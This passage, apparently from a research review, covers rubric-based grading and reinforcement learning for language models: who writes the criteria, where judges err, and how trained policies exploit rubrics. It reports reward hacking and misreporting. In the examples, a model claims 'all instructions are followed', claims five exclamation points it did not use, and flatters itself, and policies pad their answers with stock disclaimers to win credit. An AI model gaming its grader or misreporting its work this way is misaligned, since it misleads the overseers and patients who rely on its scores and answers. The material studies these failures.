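| Dietary information | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 6.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
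| Understandable output | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

Lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe. The dietitians wrote none about whether a client could understand the answer until they had read some answers, and then it became one of their main concerns. The models wrote no criteria that rewarded asking the user a question. A model's rubric would probably have given the ibuprofen answer no credit for asking about weak or numb legs.

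Some models' criteria conflicted with those of experts. After reading the answers, one model produced a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term altogether. In algebra, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but a model's criterion also required a breakdown of the next steps. Including both criteria in a rubric wouldn't resolve either conflict, so someone has to decide whose criterion to use.

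The researchers also left a gap in their own categories. They report that lay users cared whether recommended foods fit their budget, but none of the 17 nutrition categories is about cost, so the counts alone don't show this concern.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria first, that models handle basic checks of whether an answer covers the prompt, and that lay users contribute later, during usability testing. Waiting until then to involve lay users makes sense for criteria about layout, but less so for criteria about cost, because cost can change what a good answer should recommend. The study was small, and it did not test whether any group's criteria led to more accurate grades. Newer models with fuller instructions might write much better criteria than the models in the study did.

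### Experts who notice different things

If an expert writes the criteria instead of a model or a patient, someone still has to choose which expert. Sue Bloxham, whose 2011 study found that markers often judge first and consult the criteria afterward, also worked on *Let’s stop the pretence of consistent marking*, which studied 24 experienced university assessors in four disciplines. It used a form of the repertory grid, an interview method that the psychologist George Kelly developed in the 1950s. The interviewer usually presents three items, such as essays, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The person might answer, "these two argue a case and that one tells a story", and then score every item on that contrast. The method brings out what people notice in the work, which may differ from the criteria they would list if asked.

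The assessors differed in which criteria they used, how they ranked them and how they scored work against them. Among the historians, five factors in how they used criteria contributed to inconsistent marking. Even within one discipline, a student's grade may depend on which qualities the marker notices.

Two essays are hard to compare if one historian grades for argument and another for use of sources, which is a good reason to fix criteria. The same disagreement is a reason to distrust any list written by a single historian, since fixing that list would apply one person's preferences to every student. The study supports agreeing on criteria before grading more than it supports any particular set of criteria.

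When several experts write a list of criteria, the result depends on how their drafts are combined. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only criteria that reflected a consensus. This removes criteria that reflect one person's quirks, but it may also remove the most important criterion if only one expert thinks of it, as when only one of two pharmacists thinks to ask about weak legs. Keeping everything that either expert proposes would preserve that criterion, but it would also keep the quirks.

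Graders can disagree about whether a response meets a criterion even when experts have agreed on the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts that physicians gave on 34 criteria agreed on by other physicians. Each case was one criterion applied to one response, usually judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case or random, so removing a few unusually harsh graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

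For some prompts, physicians had also recorded what kind of uncertainty, if any, was present. Graders disagreed on 13.4 percent of cases where medicine had no clear answer, about the same as the 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information about the patient. Perhaps physicians fill such gaps by imagining different patients. The ibuprofen prompt doesn't give the user's age, and a doctor who pictures a healthy 30-year-old may accept advice that a doctor who pictures an 80-year-old would fail. A rubric's author can overlook the gap because they have pictured a patient too. Supplying the missing facts would help somewhat, but the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

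### Criteria taken from a reference answer

Since experts are expensive, developers often have a model write the rubric from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that it was an expert rubric writer and gave it a question and a reference answer. It had to write one sentence per criterion, clear enough for a non-expert to apply, and put each into one of four classes:

- **Essential** (weight 5): critical facts or safety checks, without which the response is invalid
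- **Important** (weight 3 or 4): key reasoning, completeness or clarity
- **Optional** (weight 1 or 2): helpful style or extra depth
- **Pitfall** (weight −1 or −2): mistakes or omissions that are common for this question

The instructions call the reference "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive" and tell the model to use it only as guidance. The warning is sensible, but the model gets only one good answer and no bad ones, and in one published example it follows that answer very closely.

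The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man should get in the first four hours when his blood is dangerously acidic, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40. The reference answer gives the calculation as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, then recommends giving only about 150 at first, for safety. The rubric lists both the formula and the dose of "about 150" as essential.

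A response might ask what caused the acidosis. If the cause is diabetic ketoacidosis, guidelines generally advise against bicarbonate at this pH, so the best dose may be none. A response that explained this would fail the essential criterion on the dose. The figures in the question are also inconsistent, because by a standard formula the man's pH and bicarbonate level give a base deficit of about 23. A response that pointed this out and recalculated would risk losing points, while one that repeated the reference's arithmetic would get full credit.

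A reference answer with little detail causes a different problem. In one chemistry example, the whole reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only the first of the rubric's seven criteria could have come from that sentence, so the model had to base the other six on the question and its own knowledge. The question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric has an important criterion, worth 4 points, for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, but no criterion for noticing that the word doesn't exist.

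The pitfalls seem to have been the weakest part. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them, the trained model's score on HealthBench conversations stayed at 37.2 percent. The researchers suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires predicting how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, so marking it "met" means the answer made the mistake. The chemistry rubric instead says that the answer must not make a certain assumption, so "met" means the answer avoided the mistake. A formula that treats all pitfalls alike will score one of these backward unless someone rewords it.

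Reference answers are still valuable. The best of six models at writing rubrics without them, GPT-4o, led to a score of 34.2 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for o3-mini, a weaker writer that had reference answers. Physicians' rubrics did no better than o3-mini's, so a good reference probably covers most of what physicians would list for an ordinary medical question. Relying on a reference is riskiest when several good answers exist or the reference is wrong.

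### Automated pipelines

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, tried to correct for the limits of a single author by using several models. Their pipeline wrote rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. It has three stages:

1. A model reads the prompt, a reference response and a set of principles for good rubrics, then drafts criteria.
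2. Other models do the same, and a model merges the drafts. It combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and keeps the higher weight.
3. A model compares two responses that scored well and writes stricter criteria to tell them apart.

Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each. For a patient whose foot turns red after ankle surgery, for example, the rubric gives 10 points for explaining that gravity and changes in circulation are the likely cause, and another 10 for listing specific warning signs. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the automated rubrics must have covered much of what physicians look for.

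The second stage addresses what Li and colleagues call the "inherent blind spots" of individual models. It works better when the models overlook different things. Suppose each of three models misses 30 percent of the criteria that matter. If their omissions are independent, the merged rubric will lack only 2.7 percent of those criteria (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but if they all miss the same ones, it will still lack 30 percent. Adding the second stage raised the HealthBench score from 63.8 to 65.0. This small gain would be consistent with the models overlooking much the same things, although a training score measures this only indirectly.

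In the third stage, the model compares two responses, both of which the existing rubric scores highly. The ibuprofen answer that asks about weak legs would lose points for not naming another painkiller, so it might never be one of the two. This stage makes the rubric stricter about qualities that high-scoring answers already have, but is less likely to reveal that the rubric underrates another kind of answer.

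Li and colleagues also left out criteria that penalize faults. When they included them, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. Without penalties, a false statement lowers a response's score only if it also causes the response to fail one of the positive criteria. Even with 30 criteria, the claim that ibuprofen leaves the body within twenty minutes would probably still not lower the score.

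### Whether models overlook their own faults

If a model hasn't learned that people on blood thinners need a warning, it may omit the warning from its answers and from the rubrics it writes. Training on those rubrics would not correct the omission. The concern is greatest when the same model, or a closely related one, writes both the answers and the rubrics.

*RubricBench* provides the clearest evidence that models miss criteria that people consider essential. For each of its 1,147 pairs of responses, a judge has to pick the one that people preferred. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Models had trouble with implied requirements, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. According to Chen and colleagues, model-written rubrics overemphasize surface features such as format and length,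 neglect feasibility and safety, and don't get much better when the models use more computation to write them.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because *RubricBench* deliberately includes many pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, and such pairs are the most likely to mislead a model. But a poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of judges, from 55.6 percent without a rubric to 42.9 percent.

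None of this shows that a rubric writer overlooks the same things as the model it grades. The nutrition study comes closer, because three of the five models that wrote criteria had also produced the answers. After reading those answers, dietitians and lay users added criteria for things that were missing or wrong, but the models did not. For example, when one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian wrote a criterion against both, but the models did not. The models mostly based their criteria on what was already in the answers, so their rubrics tended to omit whatever the answers had omitted.

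Other work that Chen and colleagues review found that rubrics differ considerably between models but are fairly consistent when the same model writes them. One model might therefore notice what another misses, but merging rubrics produced only a small gain in *RubricHub*. Both findings could be true if models differ on minor criteria but omit the same serious ones. A direct test would take expert criteria that one model's answers often fail and check whether that model's rubrics omit them more often than other models' rubrics do.

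### Disclosing what the criteria miss

Developers who can't remove the blind spots of whoever wrote the criteria can at least disclose them. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions that people should answer when they report results from language models used as judges. Question 17 is "What do the criteria miss?" and question 18 is "Whose values do they embed?" Other questions cover how the developers selected and validated the criteria, and the developers' own backgrounds, including training and, where relevant, nationality, race, gender or class.

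Question 17 is included because readers need to know the gaps before they interpret a score. For question 18, Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of an early dataset of people's preferences about harmless responses. Its creators avoided defining "harmless" because they wanted a diversity of views, but later research found that such datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority perspectives, so leaving the criteria unwritten did not make them neutral. Annotators' backgrounds can also matter. In one project on social media posts, annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

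For the ibuprofen rubric, a useful answer to question 17 might be that the rubric doesn't check general accuracy, leaves out kidney disease and has had no input from patients. A hospital that read this would know not to treat a high score as evidence of safety.

Rubric authors can disclose only the omissions they know about. Whoever wrote the bicarbonate rubric could have disclosed that it was based on one reference answer, but could have disclosed the incorrect base deficit only after noticing it. Readers can use a statement about the authors' backgrounds to guess what kinds of gaps to look for, but they may guess wrong, since two historians with the same training can notice different things in an essay. When a model writes the criteria, the developer can name the model and publish its instructions, but the model has no personal background to disclose.

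It is therefore better to put Question 17 to someone other than the author. A patient who read the ibuprofen rubric could point out within minutes that no criterion covers tablets already taken that morning. The developer would then have to change the rubric as well as the disclosure, because disclosing a gap on the card doesn't change the reward.

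## How a trained model exploits a rubric

Gaming a rubric means raising the rubric score without raising the quality the developer wants, or while lowering it. A policy can do this without planning to, because training reinforces high-scoring responses even when a flaw in the grading produced the score.

A model can exploit both the judge's errors and gaps in the rubric. An answer to the ibuprofen question might say only that the drug "isn't ideal" with a blood thinner, and the judge might accept this as naming the risk of bleeding. Another answer might cover every listed point but be so long that it includes false claims. A better judge would reject the vague warning but would still have to give the long answer full marks, because the rubric doesn't penalize false claims.

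*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes one remedy for reward hacking, defines it more narrowly, as a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. This definition excludes gaming that relies on a gap in the rubric.

### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

The crudest examples come from *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it credit. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, it put a note after each joke listing the requirements the joke met. When asked for a child's party invitation with only five exclamation points, it wrote the invitation, claimed to have used five, and then rewrote the invitation several times.

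The researchers trained the judge on verdicts by human experts, which raised its agreement with them from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against oddities such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off. They report that this solved the problem, though their evidence is a comparison of examples. After training with the better judge, the policy's invitation contains no self-praise but has ten exclamation points. Adding a criterion also helps only against tricks that someone has already noticed.

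Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on about 12,500 medical prompts and twice on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged the other, with all other settings the same. The rubrics came from RubricHub, the pipeline that merges criteria from several models.

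A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's must therefore come from differences in judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and checked how many of these new credits the panel accepted:

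exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the policy gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel models reject the one worth 3. The exploitation rate is 3 out of 10 points, or 30 percent. If one panel model had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is cautious by design.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
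|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better on this measure. In medicine with the weak judge, their rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

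The 65 percent rate covers only new credits, so it does not mean that two thirds of the final score was false. An inconsistent judge also creates some new credits by grading nearly identical responses differently. Once real improvements run out, these credits make up a larger share of the new ones, so the rate could rise even if the policy had stopped changing.

The scores are better evidence of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge with a fixed bias is wrong by a constant amount, so that bias can't explain a gap between the training score and the panel's score that widens during training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

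Results on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Training with even the weak judge therefore improved the model, at least by HealthBench's criteria, and the later decline came from training for too long.

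A developer could easily have missed GPT-4o-mini's weakness before training. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts on ordinary responses from older models, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. This modest difference became large in training. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so part of GPT-OSS-120B's exploitation rate may just reflect disagreement between equally good judges.

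### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds, which the ibuprofen question can illustrate:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 percent). The criterion is "advises asking a pharmacist and explains why", and the judge credits a response that gives no reason.
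- Treating something implied as stated (34.6 percent). The response says that ibuprofen "isn't ideal", and the judge fills in the bleeding risk.
- Imprecise matching (29.4 percent). The response warns of an upset stomach, and the judge accepts this as a warning about bleeding.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policy wrote more and more of the kind of text that the judges already credited too generously, and it doesn't seem to have found new ways to exploit them. In the most common type of mistake, nearly a third of the total, the criterion had two required parts and the judge enforced only one. Rubric writers could make the missing part harder to overlook by splitting such a criterion in two.

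Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also devised a check that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric in its instructions and had it answer the test prompts. They then calculated how probable, per token, the same policy rated those answers with and without the rubric. The difference is the self-internalization gap, which is near zero when the policy writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

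In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's score peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. But the gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because the answers used as the standard come from the same incomplete rubric.

### Building a bias into the judge

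It is hard to trace gaming to a particular weakness when a judge has many unknown ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases on purpose. Their reward was

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The feature was a set of favored words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, or a three-part layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time, on both instruction-following prompts and HealthBench, which made eight runs. They recorded the ordinary score separately so that they could see when it stopped rising with the reward.

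The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not start using blessing phrases in instruction following or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them at first, so training had little to reinforce. In the six runs with gaming, the researchers dated its start to the first step at which two measures both exceeded set thresholds: the gap between the two scores, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature.

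| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Gaming starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Favored words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. If 20 percent of good responses had it and 10 percent of poor ones did, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Within each set of prompts, gaming started later when the ratio was lower. This makes sense, since responses with a low-ratio feature tend to have lower ordinary scores, which offset part of the bonus. However, there were only six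 runs, and the order isn't perfect across the two sets.

Once gaming started, it usually spread fast. The layout was the exception. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 percent of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

Self-praise appeared last and reduced performance the most. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, and the policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored only 36.1, while those that learned favored words or blessing phrases still scored slightly above the untrained one. A developer who inspected the self-praise run at step 400 and found nothing wrong would have missed the problem that developed later.

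Inspecting steps one at a time was unreliable. A model that examined samples this way flagged nothing in three of the six runs, while AI agents that could compare early responses with late ones detected the gaming in all six.

Wang, Hao and colleagues used one small policy, and real biases are probably weaker and more mixed than the 0.5 bonus they gave a single feature. But because they changed only the bonus, their experiment shows that a judge's bias can cause gaming, which observing an ordinary training run can't establish.

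### Why an omission does more harm in training

A perfect judge would end this kind of gaming, but it could not protect a quality that the rubric leaves out. Suppose, for example, that a writer has 10 units of effort for each answer and spends *a* units on covering the important points and *b* units on checking facts, so *a* + *b* = 10. The answer's value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit spent on either task helps less than the one before. The rubric lists only coverage, so its score is *a*.

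| Coverage (a) | Checking (b) | Rubric score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

An even split between checking and coverage gives the best answer, but the score is highest when the policy does no checking. A policy that starts with a = 2 will at first improve in both score and value, and a developer who looks at the answers during this stretch will reasonably conclude that the rubric works. Past the even split, each unit moved from checking to coverage raises the score but lowers the value, and the last unit lowers it the most.

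The same rubric can be quite good for grading writers who have never trained on it. Suppose three writers have 4, 10 and 16 units of effort, and each splits them evenly between coverage and checking. Their rubric scores are 2, 5 and 8, and the values of their answers are 2.83, 4.47 and 5.66. The rubric ranks them correctly even though it ignores checking, because the writers who cover more also check more. Training on the rubric removes that connection. If the third writer put all 16 units into coverage, the score would double to 16, but the value would fall to 4.00, below the second writer's.

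Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a world with several attributes that people care about, and assume that:

- more of any attribute is better
- every attribute uses limited resources, so at the limit one can rise only if another falls
- each attribute has a minimum
- the reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those

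Under these assumptions, if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for a listed attribute and raise the reward, so optimization would not have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome isn't necessarily bad. In the effort example, the effort spent on checking can't fall below zero, so the value never drops below 3.16. Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes the value below any given level. Roughly, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, plus some technical conditions, satisfy the first requirement. The harm that a false medical claim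 can do is much harder to bound than the effort spent on checking facts.

Two of the theorem's assumptions do not always hold for rubrics. First, it assumes that listed and omitted qualities compete, as completeness and brevity do. Mentioning a pharmacist hardly competes with getting the dose right, so a rubric that lists only one of these may do little damage to the other. Second, it assumes that optimization continues until the reward is as high as possible. Actual training stops much sooner, and Mahmoud and colleagues also applied a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The theorem therefore gives the direction in which training pushes an omitted quality, but not how far a particular run will push it.

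Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as a kind of overfitting. A rubric is one estimate of what matters for a prompt, and a policy that fits it too closely also fits its errors.

Economists had studied a similar problem in the workplace. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests. Factory workers paid by the piece face a similar choice between producing more and taking care over quality or the machines.

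In their model, workers divide limited attention among several tasks. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the others, so there is less reason to reward it when performance on the others is harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when good measures of output exist.

A fixed wage works only if teachers still teach without a bonus. The equivalent in GRPO would be to give every response the same reward, which makes every advantage zero and leaves the policy unchanged. That may be the right choice when the policy already balances the qualities well, but it is a poor one when the policy starts far from a good balance, like the one in the table with a = 2.

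### Correct verdicts and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a policy gets worse on qualities the rubric doesn't list when the judging is good. For the medical run with the strong judge, they compared the final model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the base model, which is the same policy before rubric training. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the prompt's rubric and once without it.

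Three strong models compared the trained model with the base model, both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent without it. Excluding ties, the two sets of verdicts agreed on the winner for only 28 percent of prompts. Errors by the training judge can't explain this disagreement, since the same three models gave both sets of verdicts.

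In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Model judges often favor longer answers, but these judges preferred the shorter ones, partly because of their instructions. They had to rate five named qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges without these instructions might have preferred the base model less often.

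The scale for factual correctness also penalized long answers, because it counted errors. An answer with one or two minor errors got a 5, and one with three or four got a 3. If one claim in ten has a minor error, an answer with 10 claims will have about one error and an answer with 30 will have about three, so the longer answer gets a lower rating even though its claims are just as reliable.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to have more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but meeting more of these criteria had practically no correlation with the share of claims that were false. Patients still have reason to prefer the shorter answer, since a single false statement about a drug can hurt them and they can't tell which statement is false.

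Training with a better judge reduced the drop in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model beat the base model in only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a rubric.

All of these quality ratings come from models, which may make the same mistakes as one another. Human experts helped check how well the panel applied individual criteria, but they did not compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. But the decline appeared in all four runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

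### Listing what should appear and what should not

To find out why the answers grew, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as false statements or invented details. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6 percent; the rest was unclassified. In the ibuprofen rubric, the shares are 10/14 (71 percent) and 4/14 (29 percent).

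Rubrics lean this way partly because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than what it must not say. A pharmacist can write down the three or four things that the user on a blood thinner needs to hear, but not every false statement an answer might make. The single criterion "contains no false statements" would cover all of these, but to apply it, the judge has to check every claim in the response. For a criterion about the bleeding risk, the judge only has to find one sentence.

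In this case the imbalance was also a choice, because RubricHub left out penalties. Its remaining absence-based criteria used positive weights to reward a response for avoiding a fault.

During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. Over the same period, the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Disclaimers are easy to add to almost any medical answer, and they apparently did little to make these answers safer.

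The result for criteria that required the judge to verify correctness fits this account less well. These criteria made up 3.6 percent of the weight, and the policy met slightly more of them after training (39.1 percent, up from 36.2). The decline among absence-based criteria came entirely from those that prohibited particular content.

The same trained model declined much less on HealthBench prompts. Its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give absence-based criteria 22.5 percent of the weight. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because neither the training nor the rubric-free judging used them. A difference in the prompts is a more likely reason.

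The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, but they suggest doing this and updating rubrics during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a critical one. The earlier experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues comes closer to the missing test because it compared a reward for coverage alone with one that also counted factual support.

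### Students who work to the criteria

Teachers had noticed similar behavior in students long before anyone trained a model on a rubric. Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, examined how explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning in colleges and training programs. He used "criteria compliance" to describe a narrow focus on meeting the stated requirements, which can go so far that meeting them replaces learning. For example, a student who knows that an essay earns points for using sources may add a quotation to every paragraph without considering whether it supports the argument.

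Publishing criteria also has benefits. *Transparency in Assessment* cites research in which explicit criteria improved students' performance, reduced their anxiety and helped them direct their own learning. A student can read a criterion, ask why it matters and apply the reason to ungraded work. The policy in these experiments could not do this, because it received only a score during training and never saw the rubric.

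Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the base model with the rubric in its instructions. The panel gave its medical answers an average of 0.75, compared with 0.25 when it answered without the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The base model could therefore already meet most of the criteria if it knew what they were, which suggests that much of what the policy learned in training was to guess what a hidden rubric was likely to contain. More facts and another disclaimer are good guesses for nearly any medical question. The medical students who asked patients irrelevant questions in their clinical examinations were also guessing, because they couldn't see the examiner's checklist.

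## When points on one criterion make up for failure on another

Guessing at a hidden rubric raises the score because a weighted sum adds points for each correct guess, whatever else the answer gets wrong. An answer to the ibuprofen question that omits only the bleeding warning still scores 9/14, or 0.64. This is called compensation, because points from some criteria make up for failure on another.

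It is often reasonable to let a strength make up for a weakness. An essay with a dull introduction and excellent evidence may well deserve a high grade. But in a medical answer, a tip about paracetamol shouldn't make up for a missing warning about bleeding. The alternative is a conjunctive rule, which gives no points for a group of criteria unless all of them are met.

Giving important criteria large weights makes it harder, but not impossible, for points on other criteria to make up for failing them. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, four optional extras (0.3 each, 1.2 in total) could outweigh one essential fact (1.0).

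### The same points for easy and hard criteria

Let p be the probability that the policy's answer meets a criterion with weight w. If all the weights are positive, the policy can expect a reward of

expected reward = sum of w·p / sum of w

Raising the probability of meeting a criterion by 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard the improvement is to achieve. Suppose a medical rubric has a total weight of 50, with 5 points for correctly deciding whether the patient needs emergency care and 5 for a reminder to drink fluids. A stock sentence could raise the probability of including the reminder from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 0.07 to the expected reward. Better clinical reasoning might raise the probability of the right decision from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds 0.01.

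Dawes's simple sums predicted well from applicants' files that no one was changing to raise the total. The exact form of the sum may not matter much for grading finished responses either. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent improvement from changing the weights or adding up the points in stages. In training, however, the policy can move toward whatever kind of answer the sum overrates.

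### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests whether this happens. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts in three runs with different random seeds, using a weighted sum as the reward. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for recurring situations and that the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

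Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires the answer to convey suitable urgency without alarming the parent or making the referral hard to find in the text. The other requires it to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to explain what to do in each likely situation. A parent could learn many true and useful things from such an answer and still not know whether to leave for the hospital.

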